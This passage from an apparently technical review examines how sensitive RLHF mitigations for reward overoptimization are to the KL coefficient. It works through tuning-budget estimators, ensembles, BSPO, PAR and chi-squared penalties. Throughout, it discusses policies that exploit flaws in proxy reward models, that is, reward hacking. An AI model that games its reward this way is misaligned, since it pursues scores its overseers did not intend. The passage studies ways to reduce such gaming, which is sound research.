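No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. All three ways of normalizing the advantage raised both. Standardizing the advantage within each small batch raised the score more than the sensitivity (region 2). The other two methods, which divide by a range of recent returns, raised sensitivity more than the score (region 4), so their best single setting did worse than plain PPO's. Compressing the value targets with a logarithm lowered the tuned score and may have raised sensitivity slightly. Normalizing the inputs may have lowered sensitivity, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell.

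One of the region 4 methods needed more hyperparameters tuned than plain PPO did to reach 95% of its tuned score. The other, which adds a lower bound to the divisor, did better than the first when only a few hyperparameters were tuned.

Leaving out any one robot barely changed the variants' positions relative to plain PPO, so no single task produced the result. But the paper acknowledges that the five robots may have had reward scales too similar for the logarithm to help. The researchers also excluded settings at which an algorithm diverged in more than 10% of runs, and at the remaining settings they averaged only the successful runs. Excluding bad settings should have little effect on Φ, which depends only on the best ones. Excluding failed runs is more of a problem, because a method that fails once in twenty runs at its best setting looks better than it is.

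The experiment gives a reason not to assume that a reward-overoptimization mitigation will be easier to tune just because there is a plausible mechanism for it. A change can remove one source of variation between tasks and still make the best setting vary more from task to task.

### The choice of tasks

Sensitivity depends on which tasks go into the average. If the example had a third task on which every coefficient scored 1.0, the baseline's sensitivity would fall from 0.25 to 0.17 with no change in the method. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could use easy tasks to make an algorithm look less sensitive, although normalization offsets this somewhat by stretching small differences.

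In the ensemble experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, a single base-size reward model scored best at β = 0.1 on both helpfulness and summarization, so its sensitivity across those two tasks is zero. Yet its helpfulness score collapsed at β = 0.025. So the baseline can need no separate tuning for each task and still do very badly at a wrong β.

Treating reward-model sizes as tasks changes the estimate of how much tuning a method needs. The largest single reward model did best on helpfulness at the coefficient where the base-size model collapsed. A developer who expects to change reward models should include several of them among the tasks.

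### Expected best score for a given budget

Sensitivity compares full tuning on each task with none, but most tuning budgets lie between the two. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend reporting the expected best score after k random trials, the kind of curve that Kurenkov and Kolesnikov use for offline reinforcement learning. If F(v) is the probability that one trial scores at most v, then k independent trials all score at most v with probability F(v)ᵏ. Given B measured scores in ascending order, v₁ to v_B, the estimate is

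expected best of k = Σ vᵢ · [(i/B)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/B)ᵏ]

On task A with two trials, the weights on the three scores are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. The baseline's expected best is 0.4/9 + 0.7 × 3/9 + 1.0 × 5/9 ≈ 0.83. Other budgets work the same way:

| Random trials on task A | Baseline | Mitigation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
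| 5 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.004 |

Because the peaks are equal, the mitigation's advantage shrinks towards zero as the number of tuning runs grows, from large with one run to negligible with ten.

The compute each run takes also matters. If a run with the mitigation took three times as much compute as a baseline run, two mitigation runs (0.96) would take as much as six baseline runs (0.97), and the baseline would be slightly ahead. With half that compute, one mitigation run (0.92) would still beat three baseline runs (0.90).

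Dodge and colleagues found cases in which the best model depends on the tuning budget. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a neural network on sentence sentiment classification. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to 10 trials, and the neural network did for larger budgets. In another comparison, simple word embeddings were best for budgets under 2 hours, a frozen language model for budgets between about 6 hours and a day, and a fine-tuned language model for budgets of around 10 days.

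Few papers gave enough information to draw such a curve. Dodge and colleagues sampled 50 papers from a 2018 conference and found that 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the search ranges.

### Estimates from few runs

The formula samples trials with replacement, so a developer could try the same β twice. Sampling without replacement is more realistic for a small fixed grid. With two different values of β chosen at random, the expected best result on task A is 0.90 for the baseline and 0.98 for the mitigation. With three, both reach 1.0, so the mitigation has no advantage.

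The same difference led to a dispute over the estimator. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the original formula is too low on average when k is above 1, and proposed removing the bias by averaging over subsets drawn without repetition. In one of its simulations, the original formula, averaged over many samples of 25 trials, ranked two text classifiers in the wrong order at budgets of 20 to 25.

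In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied that the unbiased version varies more from sample to sample. In their simulations, the original had the lowest mean squared error. When they resampled results from two real classifiers, the unbiased version picked the worse one more often.

With few runs, the choice between the formulas matters less than chance. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, compared two text classifiers using two different samples of 25 trials. The samples gave opposite answers about whether one classifier ever overtakes the other, and switching formulas made little difference. Lourie and colleagues therefore derive confidence bands for the whole curve. The simplest bands they discuss allow an error in F of

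ε = √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

for n random trials at confidence 1 − α. With nine trials and 95% confidence, ε is about 0.45. Even the median score of a single trial could then be anywhere between the lowest and highest of the nine scores. Their own bands are narrower near the extremes, which matter most for a search, but nine runs are still far too few to show that one method needs less tuning than another.

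Extrapolation may make a small number of search trials more useful. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) derives a law for how random search converges, based on the best possible loss and the effective number of dimensions near the optimum. In tests on language-model pretraining, fine-tuning and image classification, search results followed the simple structure behind the law after only one or two trials. The tests did not include reinforcement learning against a learned reward model.

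### The search range as part of the method

The expected-best curve also depends on which values the researcher searches. Suppose the range in the example moves down a step, so that β = 0.003 replaces β = 0.1. At 0.003, the baseline scores 0.9 on task A and the mitigation scores 0.5. Both peaks remain at 1.0, but the order after a single random trial reverses, with the baseline now averaging 0.87 and the mitigation 0.82.

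Kleuker and colleagues give the same warning about their own results. They centred the search on a configuration tuned for the standard algorithm, which disadvantages the new variants and makes their successes more convincing. Someone testing a mitigation could likewise centre the β range on the baseline's best value.

Researchers had already argued about search ranges when comparing optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) re-ran an experiment in which the popular optimizer Adam had a higher test error than plain gradient descent. They got the same result when they tuned only the learning rate, as the original researchers had. When they also tuned momentum and a small constant called ε, all four optimizers reached nearly identical error rates. Tuning more than the learning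 rate also changed the optimizer rankings from *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark suite.

Their explanation is that some optimizers contain others as special cases. Adam with a very large ε behaves like gradient descent with momentum, so with enough tuning it can't do worse than that method. The same applies to many mitigations. An ensemble of one reward model is the plain baseline, and so is an uncertainty penalty with zero weight. If the search covers such settings thoroughly, the mitigation's peak score can't be lower than the baseline's, but the extra hyperparameters may still make good settings harder to find.

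Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, object that Choi and colleagues chose a search range for each dataset and reported only the best result, an approach that suits a developer with an almost unlimited budget. Choi and colleagues concede that they cannot easily quantify the effort of choosing those ranges. Teja S and colleagues instead define an optimizer as an update rule and a probability distribution over its hyperparameters that is the same for every task, then compare expected best scores at each tuning budget.

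Across nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result at every tuning budget. Variants of gradient descent were about 20% worse than this version of Adam at small budgets and 10% worse at large ones. Tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters was riskier at small budgets and came within 2–3% of tuning only the learning rate at large ones.

This protocol doesn't remove the advantage of prior knowledge either. The researchers fitted the distributions to good settings from the benchmark's own tasks, and they did not count the tuning needed to find those settings. A fairer test of a mitigation would use reward models and datasets that were not used to choose the distributions.

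### Recent work on training language models

The AlgoPerf competition, which compares training algorithms by speed, accounts for tuning in its rules. Entrants can submit an algorithm with one search space for all tasks, and the organizers score a sample of settings from it. Or they can submit an algorithm that tunes itself, and any tuning counts as training time. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that five entries beat the baseline under the first rule, but only one entry was competitive under the second. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) evaluates 13 more self-tuning entries on an updated version of the benchmark.

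In language-model pretraining, new optimizers have shown smaller gains when the baseline is better tuned. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) tested ten optimizers, some with claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, the standard choice. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the speedup fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

Results for fine-tuning are similar. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compares ten versions of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. With tuned learning rates, the versions reached similar peak scores, about 37% on one set of commonsense tasks, but one needed a rate less than a tenth of standard LoRA's. Comparing them all at the same rate would have shown large differences that tuning removes.

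The same error in a hyperparameter can also hurt one method much more than another. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. For each method, the best learning rate was a quarter of the one the researchers had fixed in advance. Compared with the best rate, the preset rate lowered LoRA's result by 3.4 percentage points and full fine-tuning's by 0.2. Full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points at the preset rates, so the choice of rate could explain the whole lead, although the figures come from different data splits.

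Reinforcement learning papers for language models usually report too little to calculate sensitivity. In *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), the researchers searched for the one PPO setting that worked best across mathematics and medical questions, then used it as the starting point for the rival methods. That setting's score is the second term of Φ, but calculating the first term would require PPO's best score on each task separately. A fair comparison would also require the same search for every rival.

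## Which mitigations have been shown to tolerate more coefficients

An experiment has to vary the KL coefficient β for both the mitigation and plain training to show that the mitigation tolerates more coefficients. Among the PPO experiments below, only those on reward model ensembles and larger reward models do this. The others compare one setting of the mitigation with one or more settings of the baseline, so they can show a higher peak score but not a wider range of usable coefficients.

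### Ensembles that penalize disagreement

The fullest comparison is in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, although it dates from 2023 and its models are small. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the main proxy reward models had 44 million and the gold model had 7 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to about 46,000 prompts. In the main experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human raters often disagree at about that rate. They trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, which changed the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

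The researchers combined the scores R₁ to R_k in three ways, where R̄ is their mean:

| Rule | Reward given to the policy |
|---|---|
| Mean | R̄ = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ |
| Worst case | The smallest of R₁ to R_k |
| Variance-penalized | R̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² |

Suppose four models score a bad response at 0 and the fifth overrates it at 5. The mean is 1, so the policy still gains by exploiting the faulty model. The worst-case reward is 0, and the variance-penalized reward with λ = 0.5 is −1 because the variance is 4.

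Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalized ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, β = 0.01, stopped the gold score from falling without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to stop the fall, which lowered performance significantly. At every β tried, both ensembles matched or beat the average final gold score of the single models. Their lead was largest at small β, so they lost less when the penalty was too weak.

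A single model needs a coefficient (β) of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, but it gets its best final gold score at 0.01, as do both conservative ensembles. With noisy labels, the plain mean did best at 0.1. Someone who tunes the single-model baseline by its gold score would therefore accept some overoptimization.

A change of reward scale is also too small to explain a twentyfold gap. If five models gave independent Gaussian scores, the lowest score would have a standard deviation about 67% as large as a single model's, so the same β would act like a penalty about 1.5 times as strong.

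The results also suggest that the variance-penalized ensemble reaches a higher peak gold score. With each method at its own best β, the ensemble's policy scored higher than a single model's policy on 63.0% of prompts when the labels were noisy and 60.2% when they weren't, averaged over five single models and three training seeds. However, these figures compare policies at the end of training, when the single models' policies had already overoptimized, so using earlier checkpoints might have narrowed the gap. The same gold model was also used to choose β and to score the policies, although both methods benefited from that.

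The sweep in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* has other limitations. Apart from the main comparison, each PPO result comes from one training seed, which the researchers justify by the low variance they observed. Flipping labels also raised the ensembles' maximum gain in best-of-n sampling from about 30% to about 75%. Random flips probably do more harm than real disagreement, because real disagreement tends to concentrate on pairs of similar quality.

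Comparing an ensemble with the average single reward model makes sense for a developer who would otherwise train only one. A developer who has already trained five could instead use the best one, if there were a way to identify it. Validation loss didn't help identify it, because in best-of-n sampling the reward model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

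All five ensemble members started from the same pretrained model. In tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, averaging such an ensemble lowered the smallest usable β by only about half.

The ensembles also tolerated longer training. When the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps at β = 0.01, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their peak. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxy reward models, the policy moved more slowly, and the ensembles' advantage was clearer after 6,000 steps than after 3,000.

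Two papers from 2025 tested related methods on larger policies, as baselines for their own proposals. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of four proxies, with up to 2.7 billion parameters each, and both conservative rules still overoptimized. This need not contradict the earlier result, because the earlier ensembles also overoptimized without a KL penalty, and the newer paper's hyperparameter table lists no β.

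*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* tested WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models (five here) into one. WARM worked for one pass through the training prompts but not for two. Neither paper varied β for these baselines, so neither tested the tolerance found in 2023.

### Larger reward models

A larger reward model can also mitigate overoptimization, because its errors are usually harder to exploit. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. After pilot runs with β = 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05, the researchers chose 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger one. Overall performance also fell much less at small β with the larger reward model.

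The larger reward model also had a slightly higher peak. With the chosen coefficients, it averaged 62.8 over 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories, compared with 62.2 for the smaller model. About 0.4 of the 0.6-point gain came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53.0% to 58.0%.

The 0.6-point lead is uncertain because 0.05 was the largest β tried. The smaller reward model might have done better with a stronger penalty, which would reduce or reverse the lead. The sweep is more informative about penalties that are too weak than about ones that are too strong.

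The researchers also did not rescale the rewards, so the same β may not have been equally strong for both models. If the larger model's scores were about two-thirds as spread out, that alone would lower the best β from 0.05 to roughly 0.0325. However, they report that PPO was quite robust to differences in reward range, and a change of scale would not explain the higher peak.

The sweep shows more tolerance on some benchmarks than on others. The smallest β gave the best AlpacaEval 2 score but reduced accuracy on GSM8K. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes the loss of other abilities as an "alignment tax" that tuning β can partly control.

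### Penalizing unfamiliar tokens

Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), the method proposed in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tries to keep the policy where the reward model has training data. It works in three steps:

1. The reward model learns to predict the next token of the responses in its training data, as well as to score whole responses.
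2. During reinforcement learning, BSPO checks each token the policy writes. If the reward model gives the token a probability of 10⁻⁴ or less, BSPO treats it as unsupported by the data.
3. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow. After an unsupported token, BSPO trains the critic to predict a very low value, −15. The policy then learns to avoid such tokens.

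Supported tokens keep their ordinary training targets, so in theory BSPO does not distort choices among familiar responses. The check for unsupported tokens also identifies responses that the proxy scores less accurately. In three PPO runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of pairs when the policy's response had only supported tokens, and on 58–62% when the response had unsupported ones.

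With proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, BSPO reached a higher gold score than plain PPO, a KL penalty, two kinds of ensemble and the constrained method of Moskovitz and colleagues. It also avoided overoptimization at KL distances where KL-penalized runs with several values of β had failed. This is evidence that BSPO improves the gold-score curve rather than just stopping at a different point on it.

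However, BSPO keeps the ordinary KL penalty in its reward, and the paper does not vary that penalty's coefficient, β. The experiments suggest a higher peak and more room to move away from the starting policy, but they do not show how much BSPO's performance would drop with a poor β.

A more realistic test used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on an existing preference dataset. GPT-4o compared the checkpoints, and Elo ratings were calculated from its verdicts. The starting policy had a rating of 1,178.

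| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,182 | 1,164 |
| Worst-case ensemble | 1,202 | 1,195 |
| BSPO | 1,225 | 1,254 |

BSPO's later checkpoint won 60.5% of comparisons with PPO's earlier checkpoint, which was the better of PPO's two, so stopping PPO at that point would not have erased BSPO's lead. Two checkpoints are too few to locate PPO's peak, though, and the researchers did not tune a KL penalty for this comparison.

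### Bounding the reward

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes Preference As Reward (PAR), which puts a ceiling on the reward. For each prompt, PAR also scores one or more responses from the starting policy. The policy's reward is

σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the proxy reward model's score for the policy's response, and r_ref is its score for the starting policy's response. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer the policy's response. With several reference responses, PAR averages these probabilities. Once a response beats the reference by a wide margin, a higher proxy score barely increases its reward.

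The researchers trained Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on two datasets. For Gemma 2 on one dataset, they compared nine versions of PPO, both at the end of one pass through the prompts and at the best of ten checkpoints. The best checkpoint was the one with the highest win rate on test prompts, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 then judged both sets of checkpoints on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives win rates against the starting policy, adjusted for response length.

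| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 70.5% | 0.1% |
| WARM | 70.0% | 60.7% |
| Rewards rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 72.2% | 47.6% |
| PAR | 69.4% | 70.8% |

This is the clearest case of equal peaks in the experiments described here. The differences in the first column are small, and PAR's final checkpoint scored 1.4 points above its supposed best one. The paper states that PAR does not improve peak performance. PAR's advantage is that its last checkpoint is as good as its best, while a developer using plain PPO has to find the right checkpoint, which took ten evaluations by the judge in this experiment.

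The paper does not test how well PAR tolerates a badly chosen KL coefficient β, which is a separate question from how well it tolerates a badly chosen stopping point. The paper lists 0.005 as its general coefficient and varies β only for plain PPO, between 0.01 and 0.1. PAR had a higher win rate than plain PPO with β = 0.1, although their proxy rewards were similar.

There is a theoretical reason to expect some tolerance. At the start of training, the policy's responses and the reference responses come from the same distribution, so PAR's average reward is 1/2. The best policy for the penalized objective must do at least as well as the starting policy, whose KL distance is zero. Since PAR's reward is always below 1, this requires

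β · KL < 1 − 1/2, and so KL < 1/(2β)

With β = 0.005, the KL distance under PAR can't exceed 100 nats, however long training lasts. For an unbounded Gaussian reward with standard deviation 1, the earlier formula KL = 1/(2β²) gives 20,000 nats. Halving β quadruples that distance but only doubles PAR's upper limit. A very weak penalty should therefore do less damage under PAR, although 100 nats may still be too far for a poor reward model.

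The sigmoid also changes the effect of a given β. Its slope near zero is 1/4, so early in training PAR with β = 0.005 behaves like plain PPO with β = 0.02. A fair sweep needs a range wide enough to include each method's best β.

With the larger model on the second dataset, PAR's win rate stayed above 60% for a long stretch but fell towards the end of training. When the researchers used GRPO instead of PPO, they saw no reward hacking even without PAR, and PAR was only slightly better late in training. They attribute this to GRPO's own normalization of rewards. The robustness PAR adds therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward model.

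### Chi-squared regularization

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) change the penalty instead of the reward. They argue that KL distance is too weak a measure of how far a policy has gone beyond its data. KL distance depends on the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new and original probabilities, while chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself.

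Suppose a bad response has a probability of one in a million under the starting policy, and the proxy badly overrates it. If training raises its probability to 10%, a 100,000-fold increase, the response adds 0.1 × ln(100,000) ≈ 1.15 nats to the KL distance, which a large enough proxy reward can outweigh. It adds about 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence.

The theory uses a quantity called the coverage coefficient:

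C(π) = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], averaged over the responses of π

C(π) equals 1 for the starting policy and is large for a policy that favours responses the starting policy rarely gives. The preference data consists of responses from the starting policy, so when C(π) is large, the data contains little information about the responses π tends to give. Chi-squared divergence, as usually defined, is C(π) − 1.

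Huang and colleagues prove that their method can do nearly as well as a comparison policy π* if it has enough preference comparisons. The number needed grows with C(π*), the single-policy concentrability, which is larger when the data covers π* less well. The trained policy therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that the data covers well, and it is never much worse than the starting policy. The guarantee is weak for a policy that the data barely covers, even if that policy is excellent. Guarantees for methods without this kind of caution typically depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

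The proof assumes a standard model of preferences in which every response has a single underlying reward. For general preferences, which can be circular, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee.

The guarantee does not remove the need to choose β. A simplified version of the argument shows why. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy's average error on the responses of π is at most ε√C(π). If training maximizes the proxy reward minus β · C(π), the true reward of the result falls short of that of π* by at most

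ε√C* + β · C* + ε²/(4β)

where C* is the coverage coefficient of π*. The second term is bias, because a strong penalty holds the policy back even where the proxy is right. The third term is the remaining overoptimization, which grows as the penalty weakens. Their sum is smallest at

β = ε/(2√C*)

Both quantities on the right depend on things a developer does not know. Estimating ε requires true rewards, and C* depends on which policy is worth competing with. The best β also changes with the data. If ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, quadrupling the comparisons halves the best β.

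The bound is fairly insensitive to β near its minimum. It rises by 12.5% when β is twice or half the best value and roughly triples when β is off by a factor of ten. These figures describe the guaranteed worst case, not measured losses, so they do not prove that the gold score is also insensitive to β.

Huang and colleagues' practical algorithm, χPO, is a one-line change to DPO, and their experiments compare the two on summarization. Neither uses a separate reward model, so the experiments do not measure how well a chi-squared penalty would work in PPO.

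### The settings that mitigations add

Several of the papers test the settings that their mitigations add:

| Mitigation | Added settings | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case ensemble | Number of reward models | Four and five mostly did about equally well, and three did worse |
| Variance-penalized ensemble | Number of reward models, variance weight λ | As above for size, and most reasonable values of λ worked |
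| BSPO | Weight on next-token prediction, support threshold, low value for unsupported tokens | Thresholds from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ worked, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ slowed improvement, and low values from −25 to −10 gave similar results |
| PAR | Number of reference responses, shape of the curve | One reference response did about as well as ten, and none did much worse |
| Chi-squared penalty | None, if it replaces the KL penalty | β still needs a value |

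A larger reward model adds no hyperparameters to reinforcement learning, but developers have to choose its size and pay for it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* presents ensembles as cheaper because a larger reward model needs a larger pretrained model, while an ensemble only needs several copies of an existing one. That argument is weaker for a developer who can download a larger pretrained model.

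BSPO adds three settings: the low value assigned to unsupported tokens, the support threshold, and the next-token weight. Developers can choose the low value without gold scores, because it only has to be below any value the critic could correctly predict, which they can work out from the lowest score the reward model gives. The support threshold is harder to choose in advance. Its usable range spans a factor of 100, but the researchers needed gold scores to find where that range ended. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* uses a next-token weight of 0.01 throughout and reports no sweep over it.

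PAR has a less obvious setting, the scale of the reward model's scores. Doubling the scores makes the sigmoid twice as steep, so the reward approaches its ceiling sooner. Adjusting β can compensate for a change of scale in plain PPO but not in PAR, where rescaling alters the shape of the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* lists as a limitation that it did not explore ceilings other than 1.

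These experiments also do not show whether the best value of an added setting depends on β. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* varied λ at several ensemble sizes but reported its sweep over β separately. If λ and β interact, a developer would have to search them together. Four values of β, three ensemble sizes and five values of λ make 60 combinations, compared with four for the plain baseline.

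### Tying the variance weight to the KL coefficient

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that links λ to β. They treat the reward for each response as uncertain and imagine an adversary who can make it worse, at a cost that depends on β. The reward that the policy should then optimize is

−β · ln E[exp(−r/β)]

where the average is over the possible values of r. When β is very large, this is the mean of the ensemble's scores. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score, so the worst-case rule is the opposite extreme. If the uncertainty is Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, the formula becomes

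μ − v/(2β)

This is the variance-penalized rule with λ = 1/(2β). The variance weight then needs no search of its own.

At β = 0.01, the tied value of λ is 50, whereas the 2023 ensemble comparison used λ = 0.5. For a response whose scores have a variance of 0.09, the penalty would be 4.5 points instead of 0.045.

The Gaussian formula can also give absurd results at such a small β. In the earlier example of four scores of 0 and one of 5, the unbiased variance estimate is 5, so the formula gives 1 − 5/0.02 = −249, although no model scored the response below 0. The exact formula gives about 0.002, almost the same as the worst-case rule. Hahami and colleagues say the Gaussian version can fall below every score in the ensemble, but still recommend it as the default for small ensembles because more detailed features of the distribution are even harder to estimate than the variance. They put the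 relative error of the variance estimate itself at about 71% with five members.

The tie could still make training more tolerant of a weak penalty. In the exact solution to the training objective, the policy depends on the reward divided by β. With the Gaussian rule, that ratio is

μ/β − v/(2β²)

Halving β doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so weakening the KL penalty strengthens the penalty on responses where the reward models disagree. With a fixed λ, both terms would only double. The stronger penalty doesn't protect against errors that all the models share, because those errors produce no disagreement.

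The paper is purely theoretical and does not measure this effect. Hahami and colleagues tie the two coefficients together for simplicity, although one limits how far the policy moves and the other sets how much to distrust the reward model. They suggest that a developer could multiply β by a separate factor, c, in the uncertainty formula, which would make the variance weight 1/(2cβ). The developer would then also have to choose a value for c.

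## Whether robustness should count when peak scores are equal

A mitigation that only matches the tuned baseline's peak score may still lose less of that score when β is poorly chosen. Whether this should count in its favor depends on how far off β is likely to be in practice and on the mitigation's drawbacks.

### The case against credit

If a developer finds a good β before release, users are unaffected by how much worse the model would have been at other values, because they receive only the finished model. Low regret then benefits only the developer, by saving some searching.

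The search can also be quick. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty, the runs reached their stopping points in 20 to 41 minutes on eight GPUs. Trying all five of their β values in sequence would take roughly two to three and a half hours.

Controllers and saved checkpoints can also make the baseline less sensitive to its hyperparameters, but neither entirely removes the need to choose them. The controller in *ReNCE* (2026), a method for training models to reason, needs an initial coefficient, a target KL distance and a horizon, which sets how fast the coefficient changes. In the reward-model experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, all runs used early stopping, yet a tuned penalty still raised win rates by 4 to 9 percentage points.

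A mitigation also brings code to maintain, extra compute and settings of its own. The extra compute can be negligible. Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularization, which penalizes large policy gradients to steer training away from narrow peaks in the proxy reward. In their mathematics runs it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so it added about 1% to the combined time of the two steps. The settings took more work. One perturbation size worked everywhere, but with learned reward models the researchers had to tune the strength of the regularization, just as they had to tune β for the KL penalty it replaced.

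### The case for credit

Searching for β requires training more than once. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used judge models that reason before scoring each response. Their longest runs took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half for the policy and half for the judge, which is about 7,700 GPU-hours. Nine such runs would take about 69,000 GPU-hours, for policies of only 4 to 8 billion parameters. A developer may well avoid using that much compute by training once, with a β from smaller runs or another project.

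Mahadik and colleagues found that hyperparameter values borrowed from another model size or dataset are unreliable. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes a large open-weight model, reports that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty. If one run uses a single penalty strength β for several domains, some of them will get the wrong value however carefully the developer searches. A method that tolerates a wider range of β would lose less performance in those domains.

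Even a developer with plenty of compute may have too few gold evaluations to tell neighbouring settings apart, and so may set the penalty too weak or too strong. A weak penalty is more dangerous because the policy can exploit its reward model and still score well on the proxy reward, which makes it look like a success. An overly strong penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, whose behaviour the developer already knows.

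### A decision rule

These arguments disagree mainly about quantities that a developer can estimate. Robustness is worth the expected loss it prevents, given the error in β that remains after affordable tuning, minus the mitigation's own cost. If the peaks differ, that difference counts too:

net benefit = (P_M − P_B) + (L_B − L_M) − c

P_M and P_B are the peak scores of the mitigation and the baseline. L_M and L_B are their expected regrets over the remaining errors in β. c is the gold score that the baseline could have gained from the money and effort spent on the mitigation, for example through more preference data.

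The numbers below reuse the two assumed curves from the discussion of regret, in which the KL distance of the mitigation's policy responds less strongly to β than the baseline's does. The peak gain is 100 points for each method, c is 5 points, and the developer is equally unsure of β for both. A borrowed β has a 40% chance of being the best value, a 20% chance each of being half or double it, and a 10% chance each of being a quarter of it or four times it. After a coarse search, β has a 25% chance each of being half or double the best value. After a fine search, it has a 25% chance each of being too low or too high by a factor of 1.4. A developer whose run ends below the starting policy keeps the starting policy, so no loss exceeds 100 points.

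| Tuning | Baseline's expected loss | Mitigation's expected loss | Net benefit with equal peaks | Net benefit if the mitigation's peak is 4 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed β, one run, last checkpoint | 25 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Borrowed β, one run, best checkpoint | 7 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Coarse search | 13 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine search | 3 | 1 | −3 | −7 |

A mitigation with a slightly lower peak can therefore be the better choice for a developer who tunes little. Adkins and colleagues plot tuned score against sensitivity, and one region of the plot is for such methods. However, the plot compares full tuning with none and leaves out the resources that tuning takes.

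If the money for the mitigation would otherwise go to tuning the baseline, it is simpler to compare the losses directly. An untuned mitigation loses 8 points, while the baseline loses 13 after a coarse search and 3 after a fine one. The mitigation is therefore better if the money would cover only a coarse search, but otherwise it is better to tune the baseline.

### One run or many pilot runs

A small team with one run has no tuned model to give its users, so the strongest argument against crediting robustness does not apply. In the example, the mitigation is worth 12 points to the team if it can't score checkpoints. The benefit disappears if it can, because choosing the best checkpoint undoes the damage from a weak penalty. The team could then set β low and pick the checkpoint at the peak. That plan assumes that β affects only where a run stops, and the win rates of Ackermann and colleagues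 suggest that this is sometimes false.

A laboratory with many pilot runs may still benefit from the mitigation, because pilot runs are usually smaller than the final one and the best β may change with scale. If the best β changes by a factor of two between the largest pilot and the final run, the laboratory belongs in the third row of the table, where the mitigation is worth using, rather than the last row, where it is not. The laboratory can estimate this change by tuning at two or three scales. It can also use the pilot runs to check whether the mitigation's own settings carry over, which a team with one run has to assume.

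### Repeated rounds of training

Some developers train in several rounds, each time collecting preferences on the latest policy's responses, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. The best β depends on the reward model, so a value that worked in one round may be wrong in the next.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models 70 or 160 million and the gold model 7 billion. In each round the gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. The researchers ran nearly every configuration with eight seeds and compared three design choices:

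| Choice | Options | Result |
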